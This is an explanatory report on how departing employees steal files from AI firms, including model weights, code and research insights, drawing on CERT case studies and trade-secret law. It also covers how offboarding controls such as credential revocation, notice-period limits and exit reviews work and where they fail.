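# Data theft by departing employees at AI firms, and what offboarding controls can prevent

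## What leaves with an employee, and the stages of a departure

Offboarding is everything an employer does to end a person's access, recover equipment and close obligations when that person leaves. At AI companies, one of its main purposes is to prevent exfiltration, which means copying or moving company information without permission to a place the company does not control. Moore, Hanley and Mundie's *A Pattern for Increased Monitoring for Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (2012) found that people who steal information from an employer often take some of it shortly before they leave. The paper used a database of insider crimes at the CERT Program, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University. According to InformIT's chapter from *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats*, which draws on the same cases, the thieves wanted the information for a new job, a business of their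 own, or a foreign government or organisation. Very few meant to sell it.

### What an AI firm holds

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever has them can run the model. RAND, an American research organisation, called them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work in its 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, because they result from everything the developer has spent on data, algorithms and computing power. A competitor with a stolen copy could serve the model to customers "at negligible marginal cost", according to *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in the memory of the chips that run them. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though a firm might not notice a theft or might not disclose it.

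An AI firm also holds the code it uses to train models, its plans for products and spending, and the results of its experiments, including failed ones, which would spare a rival from repeating them. It may also have its own designs for chips and data centres. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites the conviction of a former Google engineer for stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets, including custom hardware designs and software for training advanced AI.

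Much of the value in the code and the results lies in ideas that a person could explain in an afternoon. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the novel techniques and design know-how that materially improve an AI system. It reports that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a firm that acquired a year of a rival's insights could reach the same performance with roughly a third of the computing power. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the security of such secrets is probably more neglected than that of model weights.

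### Files and knowledge

The distinction between files and what an employee remembers matters more than the distinction between weights and code, because every technical offboarding control acts on files, devices and accounts. An employer can block the upload of a file, take back the laptop that holds it, or ask a court to order its return, but it cannot do any of this with what a person remembers.

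How much a departing employee can take without a file depends on the information. Nobody can memorise billions of model weights, and even someone who compiled a document may be unable to reproduce it from memory. In *Abrasic 90 Inc. v. Weldcote Metals, Inc.*, a 2019 case about grinding discs, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois considered a spreadsheet of prices, costs and suppliers that a company president, Joe O'Mera, had kept when he left to run a competitor. O'Mera had compiled it himself, which took about 40 hours each time. The judge still thought the file had some value to him, because it was so detailed that he could hardly remember all of it.

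Algorithmic insights are at the other extreme. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe them as often "conceptually compact" and note that they can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A lot of research material probably falls in between. An engineer may remember that a technique worked and roughly why, but not the dozens of settings that made it work. In that case, taking the experiment log saves the new employer months, while memory alone saves less time. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them.

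The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California, says that facts an employee has memorised may be trade secrets, but personal skills, talents and abilities are not. An employer also has little power to keep someone out of a new job because of what they know. Under the United States Code's *Civil proceedings* section on trade secrets, a federal court may not issue an injunction that prevents a person from entering an employment relationship, and any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows".

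Even files are only partly recoverable. In the grinding-disc case, the defendants appeared to have saved some of the material to a cloud server, and the judge noted that further copying from there might be hard to detect.

### The stages of a departure

A voluntary departure usually runs through six stages, and the employer learns of it only at the third.

| Stage | What happens | What the employer can see |
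|---|---|---|
| First contact | A recruiter, founder or former colleague approaches the employee, or the employee approaches them | Usually nothing |
| Accepted offer | The employee agrees to join the new employer | Usually nothing |
| Notice | The employee tells the employer of the decision to leave | The decision and the planned last day; the destination only if the employee names it truthfully |
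| Last day, or departure | Employment ends | Returned equipment, and answers in any exit interview |
| End of the last working credential | The last account, session, key, device or badge stops working | The true date, but only if the employer has a full list of what it issued |
| Start of the new job | The leaver begins work elsewhere | Public announcements, and whatever the leaver or the new employer discloses |

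The order of the last three can change. An employer may cut off access on the day of notice, weeks before employment ends, and a forgotten account may still work after the new job begins. In a dismissal, the employer gives notice, and the employee may not have a new job yet.

Employees can wait a long time between accepting an offer and giving notice. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Protecting Trade Secrets Throughout The Employment Life Cycle* (2022), a consensus guide by American trade-secret lawyers, describes an executive at Bimbo Bakeries who accepted a competitor's offer on October 15, 2009. He gave notice on January 4, 2010, and named the competitor only on January 13, two days before he was due to leave. He kept attending strategy meetings during the 81 days before he gave notice, and he used at least three external storage devices to load confidential information onto a personal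 computer. Bimbo won a preliminary injunction that kept him from the new job, but that was before Congress set the current limits on federal trade-secret injunctions in 2016.

Employees can have innocent reasons for this silence. Many honest people say nothing until their new contract is secure. The Sedona Conference advises departing employees to answer truthfully if asked where they are going, but accepts that they may have no duty to give details and may have good reasons not to, such as a promise of confidentiality to the new employer.

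Before an employee gives notice, an employer may have a record of the copying but no reason to think it matters. The thieves in the CERT cases mostly took information they already had permission to use, at work and during normal hours, which makes theft very hard to distinguish from ordinary work. Moore and colleagues illustrate this with Steve, a fictional programmer based on the real cases. Steve accepts an invitation from a former colleague, Gary, to join a rival start-up, and over the last six months of the year he downloads his employer's source code piece by piece. Some co-workers notice, but take him for a workaholic. Early in December he downloads the last major component, then resigns with effect from the end of the year, citing family reasons. His employer works out what happened only months later, when customers start to cancel orders.

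### When each control begins to act

Employers have three main controls for this period:

- **Revocation** is disabling a person's accounts, sessions, keys, devices and badges. It stops copying through each of these as it goes dead, and is complete only when the last working credential stops working. The time between the event that should end access and that moment is the revocation delay.
- **Notice-period limits** restrict what a person can reach or copy between notice and departure, and begin to act at notice. The strictest common form is garden leave, a paid notice period in which the employee remains employed but does no work and has no access.
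- **An exit review** is a search of a leaver's past activity, devices and files for signs of exfiltration, usually with an interview. It also begins at notice or later, but it reaches back over a lookback window, the number of days before departure that the review covers.

Revocation and notice-period limits can stop only copying that happens after they take effect. An exit review can find earlier copying but cannot undo it. Finding it may still help a great deal. InformIT's chapter describes a researcher whose former employer noticed his downloads after he had started a new job. Police arrested him before he could move the documents, valued at $400 million, onto the new employer's network. The former employer was lucky to discover the downloads in time, because a departing employee can duplicate a file any number of times before anyone notices.

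So the two questions to ask of any theft are which copying happened after a given control would have acted and what the employer knew at that point.

Steve finished copying before he gave notice, so neither revoking his access within a minute nor putting him on garden leave would have prevented it. An exit review with a 30-day lookback window from December 31 would go back to about the start of the month. It should catch the last download, which might prompt a longer search, but it would not cover the previous five months. His employer knew nothing about the rival before he left.

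Christopher Frankel stepped down as chief executive of the brokerage Alpine Securities in July 2018 and stayed on as a consultant until October. According to the Eleventh Circuit's *The Hurry Family Revocable Trust v. Christopher Frankel* (2026), he collected documents as he was leaving. In his last days as chief executive, he emailed his personal account a list of the firm's top 50 accounts, and then sent himself hundreds of pages more. If Alpine already knew he was leaving, it could have stopped those messages by blocking email to personal accounts, although he might have found another route. Revoking his access when the consultancy ended would have been months too late.

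Sometimes an employer has grounds for suspicion before an employee gives notice. In the grinding-disc case, Colleen Cervencik, until recently the company's IT manager, accepted O'Mera's job offer on June 16, 2018 and resigned on June 22. Between those dates, O'Mera and another former colleague asked her for data from the company's shared drive, and she collected it for them. Controls triggered by her resignation could not have stopped that. But the company had lost its president and two sales staff since January, and could have monitored more closely who was copying data.

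### Trade secrets and "reasonable measures"

Offboarding also affects whether an employer can later win in court. This matters especially to AI firms, because other forms of intellectual property protect their technology rather poorly. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* cite this weak protection and fierce competition for engineers as reasons companies are turning to trade-secret suits against competitors and former employees.

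The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. Under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021) for that law, almost any business, scientific or technical information, in any form, can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Model weights, code, chip designs and unwritten methods can all qualify.

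Misappropriation includes acquiring a secret by improper means as well as disclosing or using it, so an employer can sometimes take legal action before a rival has used the file. Improper means include theft and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering or working something out independently.

The first condition makes offboarding a legal matter. If a company does little to protect its information, courts may not treat that information as a trade secret. Orrick's *Don't Rock the Boat* (2018), a law firm's summary of a dispute between two boatbuilders, describes how Yellowfin Yachts lost its claim against a former vice president of sales who had allegedly downloaded hundreds of files on his last day. He had never signed an employment agreement with confidentiality clauses, and the appeals court agreed that Yellowfin had not done enough to keep the information secret.

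The grinding-disc company's request for a preliminary injunction failed in much the same way. More than a third of its employees could open the entire shared drive, many using the same password, and almost none had signed a confidentiality agreement. The judge also held the company's handling of departures against it. The company asked leavers for its equipment, but nobody asked O'Mera, Cervencik or a departing salesman what information they held, or told them to return it. It had also rejected a new IT manager's proposal to require leavers to remove company data from their personal devices.

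Courts differ on what counts as reasonable measures to protect trade secrets. The Sedona Conference quotes a federal court in Massachusetts that did not require an "impenetrable fortress" and thought confidentiality agreements ordinarily sufficient, while the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois held that an agreement alone is not enough. The Sedona Conference recommends an exit interview partly for this reason. At the interview, the employer recovers devices and records, confirms that passwords and remote access no longer work, reminds the employee of continuing duties, and asks for a signed statement that the employee has kept nothing. The employer cannot force anyone to sign, but a record of the request is still evidence of reasonable measures.

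The grinding-disc company argued that no computer security could have stopped officers as senior as O'Mera and Cervencik from taking what they wanted. The judge doubted this, and said the legal standard was whether the company's precautions matched the value it claimed for the information, not whether a control would have worked. An employer therefore has reason to question a departing employee and ask for its files back even if the copying ended long before the employee gave notice.

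## When departing employees take material

Estimating how often employees finish copying before they give notice requires dates, and most of the evidence that includes them comes from one team at CERT, which published studies in 2009, 2011, 2012 and 2013 from the same growing database of American cases. Their best-known finding is that over half of the thieves took at least some material within 30 days of departure. This is a fair rough description of the people who got caught, but a much weaker guide to how much theft an offboarding control would prevent.

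### The 48 cases

*A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) compares 48 thefts. The researchers searched court records and news reports for crimes committed and prosecuted in the United States, and kept the cases with enough detail to follow.

Of the 48 insiders, 56% (27 people) stole something within a month of leaving, and 29% (14 people) began stealing more than a month before they left. These groups can overlap, because someone can start early and continue until they leave. About two-thirds had already accepted another job or started a competing company when they stole. The timing seems particular to this kind of crime. Across the whole database, which also covers fraud and sabotage, only 9% of insiders acted within a month of leaving, probably because an employee who makes money from fraud usually needs to stay in the job.

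The 56% figure is vague because Moore and colleagues count the month from "resignation" in one place and from "departure" in another. If an employee gives two weeks' notice, a month before resignation is about six weeks before departure. Only three-quarters of the insiders were current employees when they committed the crime, so some thefts "within a month" may have happened after the last day.

An earlier version of the study has a similar problem. *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property for Business Advantage* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2009) covered 35 cases and reported that 65% stole within a month of resignation, but that 37% stole within a month of departure. These could be two separate measurements, but by 2011 the study gave the same figure, 56%, for both.

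Even with perfect definitions, a result of 56% in a random sample of 48 cases would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to 70%. These cases are also not a random sample, and Moore and colleagues warn that nobody can generalise from them "with any degree of confidence".

### The gap between the last theft and departure

In 2012, Moore and colleagues advised employers to examine a departing employee's last 30 days. Moore, McIntire and colleagues then tried to work out how far back a review should go. In *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (2013), they measured how many days passed between the last confirmed theft and departure. Each unauthorised transfer of the employer's information off its network or premises counted as a theft.

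By then the database held 93 thefts of intellectual property. A case qualified only if the theft happened before the employee left and was discovered afterward. Forty-five cases did not fit this sequence or had no record of it, and another 22 fitted but had missing or inexact dates. That left 26 with dates accurate to within a day. Most of these dates came from a single source, so the researchers could not cross-check them.

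They then used statistical software to find the standard curve that best matched the 26 gaps, and the best match was a geometric distribution. To see how it works, start at the day of departure and walk backwards. Each day has the same probability, p, of being the day of the last theft, provided that no later day was. The software estimated p at 0.02049, or about 2% a day. The chance of walking back n days without meeting a theft is (1 − p)^n, so the share of thieves whose last theft falls inside a lookback window of n days is:

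1 − (1 − p)^n

For 14 days, 0.97951 multiplied by itself 14 times is about 0.75, which leaves 25%.

| Lookback window | Share of last thefts inside it, by the formula | Figure in the 2013 study |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 25% | None given |
| 21 days | 35% | Slightly more than 30% |
| 30 days | 46% | None given |
| 60 days | 71% | Almost exactly 70% |
| 130 days | 93% | Longer windows add very little |

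The study's figures differ a little because they come from a simulation. Moore and colleagues plotted 1,000 artificial data sets generated from the fitted curve, rather than the raw data, because 26 cases are too few to show every gap that could occur. But a simulation drawn from a curve adds no new information about thieves, so the 70% figure reflects only the fitted curve plus random noise. Moore and colleagues nevertheless report it in their conclusion as an observed result, with insiders stealing in the last 60 days "70% of the time".

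The curve also fits badly. A goodness-of-fit test gave a p-value of 0.017 (unrelated to the p in the formula), which means that if the gaps followed this curve, a mismatch this large would appear in fewer than 2% of samples. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this but use the curve anyway, arguing that it was the best of the candidates and errs towards a longer window.

The 48 cases provide a rough check on the formula. Anyone who stole in the 30 days before departure also had their last theft in those 30 days, so the two studies measured nearly the same thing at that point. The formula gives 46%, and the 48 cases gave 56%. This is consistent with the claim that the curve is conservative, but the samples and definitions differ enough that the comparison proves little.

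The fit is also no evidence that insiders rush before leaving. If someone stole files on a random 2% of days throughout a long career, the time between their last theft and their departure would follow exactly this geometric curve. Moore and colleagues had expected insiders to make decisions faster as departure approached, but the distribution is consistent with a steady habit too. Better evidence for a rush is that only 29% of the 48 insiders began stealing more than a month before they left.

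### Catching a thief versus stopping a theft

These percentages estimate the share of thieves an exit review would have a chance of catching. Cutting off access when employees give notice would probably stop a far smaller share of theft.

If every thief gives two weeks' notice, a common period in the United States, the formula implies that 25% of them steal something in those two weeks and the rest have already finished. Walking everyone out on the day they give notice would therefore interrupt at most a quarter of the thieves, while a 60-day exit review could find traces of about 70%. With 30 days' notice, the formula puts the share who steal during the notice period at 46%. But the data are American, and thefts might also start earlier in countries with longer notice periods.

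Even that 25% overstates how much theft would be prevented by cutting off access at notice, because an employee's last theft may follow months of earlier ones. One insider in the 48 cases sent documents to a foreign company for almost two years before she resigned. If she made her final transfer in the last week, she would count towards the 25%, but cutting off her access at notice would have prevented only the end of the theft.

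*Understanding Insider Risk* (Osterritter, 2022), a CERT slide presentation, describes a computer engineer who stole material both before and after giving notice. While on medical leave, the engineer downloaded proprietary documents from outside the United States, and a foreign firm offered the engineer a job developing telecommunications software. The engineer then returned to work, downloaded more than 200 technical documents unrelated to the job, and carried two large bags of material out past the security cameras. The engineer resigned the next day, then went back to the site and downloaded more. A random search at the airport found trade secrets worth $600 million.

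Revoking this engineer's access at resignation would have prevented only the final visit. A same-day review going back one week could have found the 200 documents while the engineer was still in the country.

The 70% figure assumes that the reviewer recognises the last theft, but Moore and colleagues left open how an employer should tell theft from ordinary work. It also assumes that most of the harm comes after departure, which is reasonable for a programmer taking code to the next job but not for someone who has already sent model weights to a buyer. The formula also gives every last theft the same weight, whether the person took one price list or an entire code repository.

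### Which thieves the data leave out

A theft enters CERT's database only if somebody discovers it, identifies the culprit, and takes the matter to court. *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases* (Hanley, Dean and colleagues, 2011) cites a survey in which organisations said they had handled 72% of insider events internally, without legal action or the police.

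The timing figures probably overrepresent late thefts, because employers mostly check a departing employee's last few weeks and many do not keep detailed logs for much longer. Someone who finished copying a year before resigning is therefore less likely to be caught and to appear among the 26 cases. The true share of last thefts within 60 days could be well below 70%.

The 2013 study's rules create a bias in the other direction, because they excluded anyone whose theft was discovered before departure, including during the notice period. If employers watch people more closely after they give notice, the 25% for the last two weeks would be too low. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

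Many of the 48 employers learned of the thefts from customers, from co-workers or from the sudden appearance of a competitor. Where CERT could identify who discovered the theft, it was a non-technical employee 72% of the time. In one case, former colleagues saw an ex-employee at a trade show demonstrating a lightly modified version of their company's product. An AI firm is unlikely to discover a theft this way, because a rival can use a stolen training technique inside its own data centre, and outsiders might notice only a better model.

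InformIT's chapter from the CERT guide adds that the database contained no case of a system administrator stealing intellectual property. The chapter calls it a misconception that administrators are the biggest threat, but cautions that some may be stealing without being caught. This gap in the evidence is serious for an AI company, because the people who run its computing clusters may be able to reach both the model weights and the logs.

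The cases are also old. In the 50 thefts that Hanley and colleagues examined, insiders who used removable media mostly chose CDs before 2005, and memory sticks or external drives afterwards. A little over half of the cases came from information technology and telecommunications, so some of the employers resembled AI companies. But every CERT timing study predates today's large language models, cloud-based development and routine remote work, so applying "70% in 60 days" to an AI laboratory in 2026 is an extrapolation.

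In *The prince of insiders*, Whitty, Ruddy and colleagues (2024) studied 86 court cases from 1985 to 2020, nearly all American. They used behaviour sequence analysis, which counts how often one event directly follows another and compares this with chance. In many cases, the insider stayed at the company after the first theft and kept stealing. Other insiders had joined in order to steal. Whitty and colleagues see this as contradicting earlier research, in which the thief takes the material and abruptly leaves.

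The contradiction is smaller than it looks. CERT's 2013 study records only the last theft, so its figures could include many people who stole for months before leaving. The samples also differ. Whitty and colleagues describe one insider who photographed patient records so that accomplices could raid the victims' bank accounts. CERT would class that as fraud, and that sort of thief has good reason to stay employed. Some of the links in their analysis also rest on very few cases, often three to six. Still, their study is a useful warning against treating departure as the only dangerous time, because someone who sells material in portions over several years may never trigger an offboarding control.

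### What vendors and surveys count

Companies that sell monitoring software could in principle fill some of these gaps, because they observe employees who never end up in court. But they profit when employers worry about departing employees, and their headline numbers rarely measure the same thing.

The most relevant figure comes from DTEX, which sells software for detecting insider threats. According to BetaNews' *12 percent of employees take IP with them when leaving a job*, DTEX reported in 2022, based on hundreds of insider threat investigations, that 12% of employees take sensitive intellectual property when they leave. BetaNews doesn't define "take", so the 12% might include both a designer who kept an old presentation and an engineer who copied a code repository. Employers also tend to investigate people who already worry them, so if the 12% is a share of those investigated, the rate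 among all leavers is probably lower.

DTEX Systems' press release *Layoffs Fuel 35% Increase in Data Theft by Departing Employees* (2023) based its figure on the company's investigations during 2022. The increase could reflect more theft per departing employee, but it could also reflect more layoffs or more customers asking DTEX to investigate.

Securonix, another security vendor, counted incidents instead of people. It found that "flight risk" employees, meaning those identified as about to leave, carried out 60% of data exfiltration incidents, according to BetaNews' *Departing employees and the risk to corporate data*. This figure doesn't measure the share of leavers who steal, so both vendors' numbers could be right: most leavers might take nothing while a minority of them cause most of the incidents. "Flight risk" is also a prediction, and some of these employees may have stayed.

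The large 2026 reports are more current but contain less about leavers. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* puts "privilege misuse", roughly the deliberate abuse of legitimate access, at 3% of breaches, down from 7% in 2025 and 8% in 2024. SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report*, a vendor's summary, adds that people inside the organisation played a part in 12% of breaches, down from 18%. That count includes honest mistakes and is unrelated to DTEX's 12%. The data cover more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025.

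A falling share does not mean that insiders are stealing less. Verizon's "system intrusion" category, which is mostly hacking by outsiders, grew from 36% to 61% of breaches over the same three editions, and that alone would shrink every other category's share. The figures also exclude thefts that employers never notice.

DTEX also publishes an annual survey of the cost of insider incidents, conducted by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. For the 2026 edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m*, Ponemon interviewed 8,750 security and IT practitioners at 354 organisations. The average organisation lost $19.5 million to insider incidents in a year. Negligence and mistakes accounted for $10.3 million, malicious acts for $4.7 million, and "outsmarted" employees, such as those who fell for a phishing message, for $4.5 million. The malicious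 category combines data theft with sabotage, fraud and unauthorised disclosure.

None of these categories separates people who were about to leave from everyone else, so they cannot be used to update CERT's timing figures. But even by a monitoring vendor's own numbers, malicious insiders cost the average organisation less than half as much as careless ones. The balance might differ at an AI firm, where losing a single set of model weights could do more damage than many ordinary mistakes.

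### Who takes what, and why

Moore and colleagues sorted their 48 cases into two types. An Entitled Independent acts mostly alone and takes information to a new job or a side business. An Ambitious Leader recruits insiders to steal for some larger purpose, such as founding a competitor.

| | Entitled Independent (27 cases) | Ambitious Leader (21 cases) | All 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took material from their own area of work | 74% | 86% | 79% |
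| Helped to develop what they took | 37% | 62% | 48% |
| Stole despite an agreement on who owned the material | 41% | 48% | 44% |
| Showed signs of dissatisfaction with the job | 33% | 10% | 23% |
| Planned the theft more than a month before departure | 33% | 71% | 50% |
| Began stealing more than a month before departure | 19% | 43% | 29% |
| Used explicit deception | 22% | 43% | 31% |

Just over half of the 48 held technical positions. In the overlapping set of 50 cases that Hanley and colleagues studied, 44% were engineers or scientists, 18% managers, 14% salespeople and 10% programmers. Trade secrets such as product designs and formulas were the most common target, at 52% of cases, followed by internal business information at 30% and source code at 20%. Some people took more than one kind.

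CERT attributes much of this theft to employees' feeling that the work belongs to them. An employee works on a product for years, is praised for it, and comes to think of it as partly their own. Then the employer refuses them a raise, a promotion or a transfer, and a competitor makes an offer. One insider had heard that his efforts saved the company "millions of dollars", which Moore and colleagues think strengthened his sense of entitlement.

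The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The table supports the claim that people mostly take material from their own area, but fewer than half had helped to create what they took. Moore and colleagues expected Entitled Independents to be the likelier type to take their own work, but found the opposite. They also count a signed ownership agreement as a sign of entitlement, which is odd because anyone who has signed one has at least read that the employer owns the work. Opportunity alone could explain much of the pattern, since almost three-quarters of the insiders had authorised access to what they stole, and most employees have the best access to their own projects.

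The case for entitlement is stronger for source code. Hanley and colleagues found that insiders often claimed to own the code they had written, and so to be entitled to take it. Two contract developers told a former client to stop using programs that they considered theirs. When the client kept using them, the developers logged in remotely and downloaded the source code. Engineers at AI firms write a lot of code and often move to companies that need very similar code, so this belief may well be common among them, though CERT did not study this group.

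In 37% of the Entitled Independent cases, the insider had no real plan for the information and took it in case it became useful. Another third used it to get a new job or to help the new employer. Relatively few in this group tried to deceive their employer, perhaps because they did not think they were doing anything wrong. Someone like this might well respond to a clear reminder that the files belong to the company, though a person who has spent months planning the theft with a competitor probably would not.

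Whitty and colleagues portray insiders as more calculating. They asked GPT-4 to score quotations from 29 of their insiders for Machiavellianism, a tendency to charm, deceive and manipulate. The average score was 3.82, against 3.35 in the general population. This is weak evidence, because prosecutors quote the remarks that make a defendant look deceitful, and a language model's rating of those remarks is hard to compare with a score from a personality questionnaire.

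Thefts for a foreign beneficiary are more deliberate. *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Inside the United States Involving Foreign Governments* (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013) examined 29 cases from the CERT database. More than 70% of these insiders were scientists or engineers, compared with 21% in thefts that benefited an American organisation. At least 18 of the insiders took material from both inside and outside their own jobs. Insiders planned the theft in 26 cases and tried to conceal it in 27, for example by deleting files, using other people's logins or lying in the exit interview.

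Foreign organisations clearly made the first approach in only six of the 29 cases. In 11 others, the insider contacted the foreign organisation, hoping for a job or other personal gain, and apparently received no help with the theft. In most of the 29 cases, the insider stole the material shortly before resigning or taking another position. Two were caught in airport searches with one-way tickets to the country that would have received the material.

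## Cutting off access: how revocation works and where it fails

Cutting off access on someone's last day can still prevent some thefts. About a quarter of the 48 insiders in CERT's 2011 comparison were not current employees when they stole, and some of them had probably left but still had access. Revocation is easier to automate than the other two controls, and some regulators set deadlines for it in hours, but it is hard to find everything that needs revoking.

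### The chain of steps

Large employers mostly run revocation as a chain, in which each step sets off the next:

1. The personnel system records the departure. A manager or human-resources officer enters the last day, and other software picks up the change.
2. The identity provider, the central service through which employees sign in, disables the person's account. No new sign-in should succeed after this.
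3. The identity provider tells connected applications, such as email, chat and code hosting, to deactivate the person's accounts there too.
4. Administrators or software end live sessions, so that a browser window someone left open stops working.
5. Device-management software locks or erases laptops and phones remotely, and somebody collects them.
6. The security office cancels the badge.

If a manager reports on Monday that someone left on Friday, even perfect automation starts revoking access three days late. The US government's main catalogue of security controls includes an enhancement meant to reduce this delay. Under the enhancement, automated systems notify the right people of a termination, disable access, or do both, according to the text reproduced by The Aerospace Corporation.

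Contractors' access is harder to revoke, because the employer's personnel system may have no record of them. ReliabilityFirst's *Enforcement Explained*, an article by a regional regulator of the American power grid, reports "many noncompliances" with the industry's deadline for removing access and discusses them as a vendor management problem. A utility may not know that a vendor's technician has left until the vendor says so.

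The fifth step has a different weakness, because a remote lock takes effect only when the device next connects to the internet. Someone who keeps a laptop offline can go on reading whatever is stored on it, so remote locking is a poor substitute for getting the laptop back. But a missing laptop is at least easy to notice, since most employers have a list of the equipment they handed out.

### What a disabled account leaves open

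Disabling the central account blocks new sign-ins, but it may do nothing to a session that has already started.

When an employee signs in, the identity provider gives their browser a session token, a signed piece of data that identifies the person and carries an expiry time. The application checks the signature and expiry time on every request, but it usually doesn't check whether the account is still active, because that would slow each request and make the application fail whenever the identity provider did. If an employee gets a one-hour token at 4:55 p.m. and the employer disables the account at 5:00, the token still works until 5:55. Many applications also start their own session after the first sign-in, and some of these last days or weeks.

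An hour is long enough to copy a large model if the session can reach its weights. A connection of one gigabit per second can carry 450 gigabytes in that time, enough for a model with 225 billion weights at two bytes each. A firm that limits how fast data can leave its network would lose much less.

Other kinds of access may never have depended on the central account:

- An SSH key lets an engineer log in to a server without a password. The server keeps its own list of keys that it accepts, so the key works until someone removes it from that list, on every server that has a copy.
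- An API key is a long string that a program sends to a service to prove that it may use it. Anyone who has the string can use it, from any computer.
- A cloud role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a limited time. A session under the role can outlast the account that started it. An engineer with enough authority could also have given an outside account permission to use the role.
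- A service account belongs to a piece of software, such as the system that launches training runs. Several engineers may know its password, and none of their departures closes it.
- An AI agent that writes code or runs experiments for an employee may hold tokens and keys of its own. If it runs on a personal computer or a rented server, it can keep using them after the employee has gone.

Security specialists call most of these "non-human identities". *We Are Fixing the Wrong Problem in Non-Human Identity Security*, from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, applies the term to service accounts, keys, tokens, bots and automated agents, and criticizes companies for still governing them with methods designed for human users. *The Layoff Aftershock No One Talks About*, from the same group, describes the result. Developers create such credentials all the time, for a build script or a chatbot,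 and they rarely go through any offboarding when their creator leaves.

AI firms probably have more reason than most employers to delay revoking a departing employee's access. A training run can last for weeks, and if an engineer started it under a personal credential, revoking that credential may stop the run. A manager then has a strong reason to leave the credential active until the run finishes.

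Revoking access doesn't protect personal copies, because a leaver can read them without any credential from the employer. In *Entre iCloud et iMessage, les pratiques internes d’Apple questionnées par l’affaire OpenAI*, Onizuka (2026) cites former Apple employees who say that the company offers new staff the option of linking their personal iCloud account to their work. An iPhone can use only one iCloud account for most functions, so work files and family photographs can end up in the same place. Apple can disable a leaver's work account, but the leaver keeps the personal iCloud account and any work files in it.

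### The slowest credential

The slowest credential sets the revocation delay, so an average is misleading. Suppose an engineer leaves an AI firm and the credentials stop working after these times, which are assumptions for illustration:

| Credential | Time until it stops working |
|---|---|
| Central account | 10 minutes |
| Badge | 30 minutes |
| Email session | 1 hour |
| Code-hosting session | 8 hours |
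| Cloud role session | 12 hours |
| SSH key on a training cluster | 6 days |
| API key saved in a script | 90 days |

The median is 8 hours and the mean is about 14 days, but the revocation delay is 90 days. Closing the central account in one minute instead of ten leaves the delay at 90 days. Replacing the API key on the last day cuts it to 6 days, and removing the SSH key as well cuts it to 12 hours.

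A firm should do this calculation separately for its most sensitive material. If the forgotten API key gives access only to a weather service and the SSH key gives access to the servers that store model weights, the delay that matters for the weights is 6 days.

The number of credentials matters too. If an employer overlooks each credential with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n credentials survives is:

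1 − (1 − q)^n

If an employer overlooks 2% of credentials when it revokes access, an engineer who had 50 has a 64% chance of leaving with at least one that works. To get this below 5%, the employer would have to overlook no more than about one in a thousand. Alternatively, it could have engineers do the same work with five credentials, which lowers the chance to about 10% at the same error rate. These figures assume that the errors are independent, which they probably aren't, because an employer that forgets one API key tends to forget the others, but having more credentials still makes it more likely that one will be missed.

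In April 2022 Block, the parent company of the payments service Cash App, told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that a former employee had downloaded customer reports on December 10, 2021. The person had used such reports regularly in the job, but downloaded these after their employment ended. The reports contained full names and brokerage account numbers, and for some customers also the value and contents of their portfolios. Block said it was contacting about 8.2 million current and former customers. It did not say in the filing which credential still worked or how long the person had been gone. Timely revocation should have prevented the download, since it relied on access the person no longer had any reason to have.

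### Ways to shorten the delay

Four technical remedies address different parts of the problem, and a firm would need most of them.

SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), a standard format for messages about user accounts, handles the third step in the chain. When the identity provider disables someone, it sends each connected application a message that marks the person's account inactive, so administrators don't have to do this by hand in each application. SCIM reaches only the applications that support it and that somebody has connected. Some identity providers send these updates in batches, which can delay them by half an hour or more. An application that receives the message may also block new sign-ins but leave an open session running, or leave a key that the person created there working.

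Two standards from the OpenID Foundation, the Shared Signals Framework and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), can help end live sessions early. Shared Signals covers how one system sends signed security messages to another, and CAEP defines what some of these messages mean, including "session revoked". In the earlier example, the identity provider would send this message when the employer disabled the account at 5:00, and the application would end the session within seconds or minutes instead of accepting the token until 5:55. Both systems have to support the standards, and even then the receiving application is not required to end the session. Neither standard helps with an SSH key on a server that does not receive the messages.

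Short-lived credentials expire without a revocation message. Instead of a permanent SSH key, an engineer gets a certificate each morning that lasts, say, eight hours. Getting the next one requires signing in through the central account, so once the employer disables that account, the engineer loses access when the current certificate expires. That takes at most eight hours, and an average of four if people leave at random points in the certificate's life. Shorter lifetimes reduce the delay but interrupt people more often. Long training runs need automatic renewal, which a firm should tie to a service account that a team controls, so that the run continues after an engineer leaves and the engineer doesn't keep access through it.

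The fourth remedy is a credential inventory, a list of every key, token and service account that records who owns it, what it gives access to and when someone last used it. On an employee's last day, the employer transfers the credentials that person owns to new owners and replaces any secret the person could have copied, because a copied key still works after its ownership changes. An employer can't revoke an API key it doesn't know about, so an inventory is useful even though it is tedious to maintain and always somewhat incomplete.

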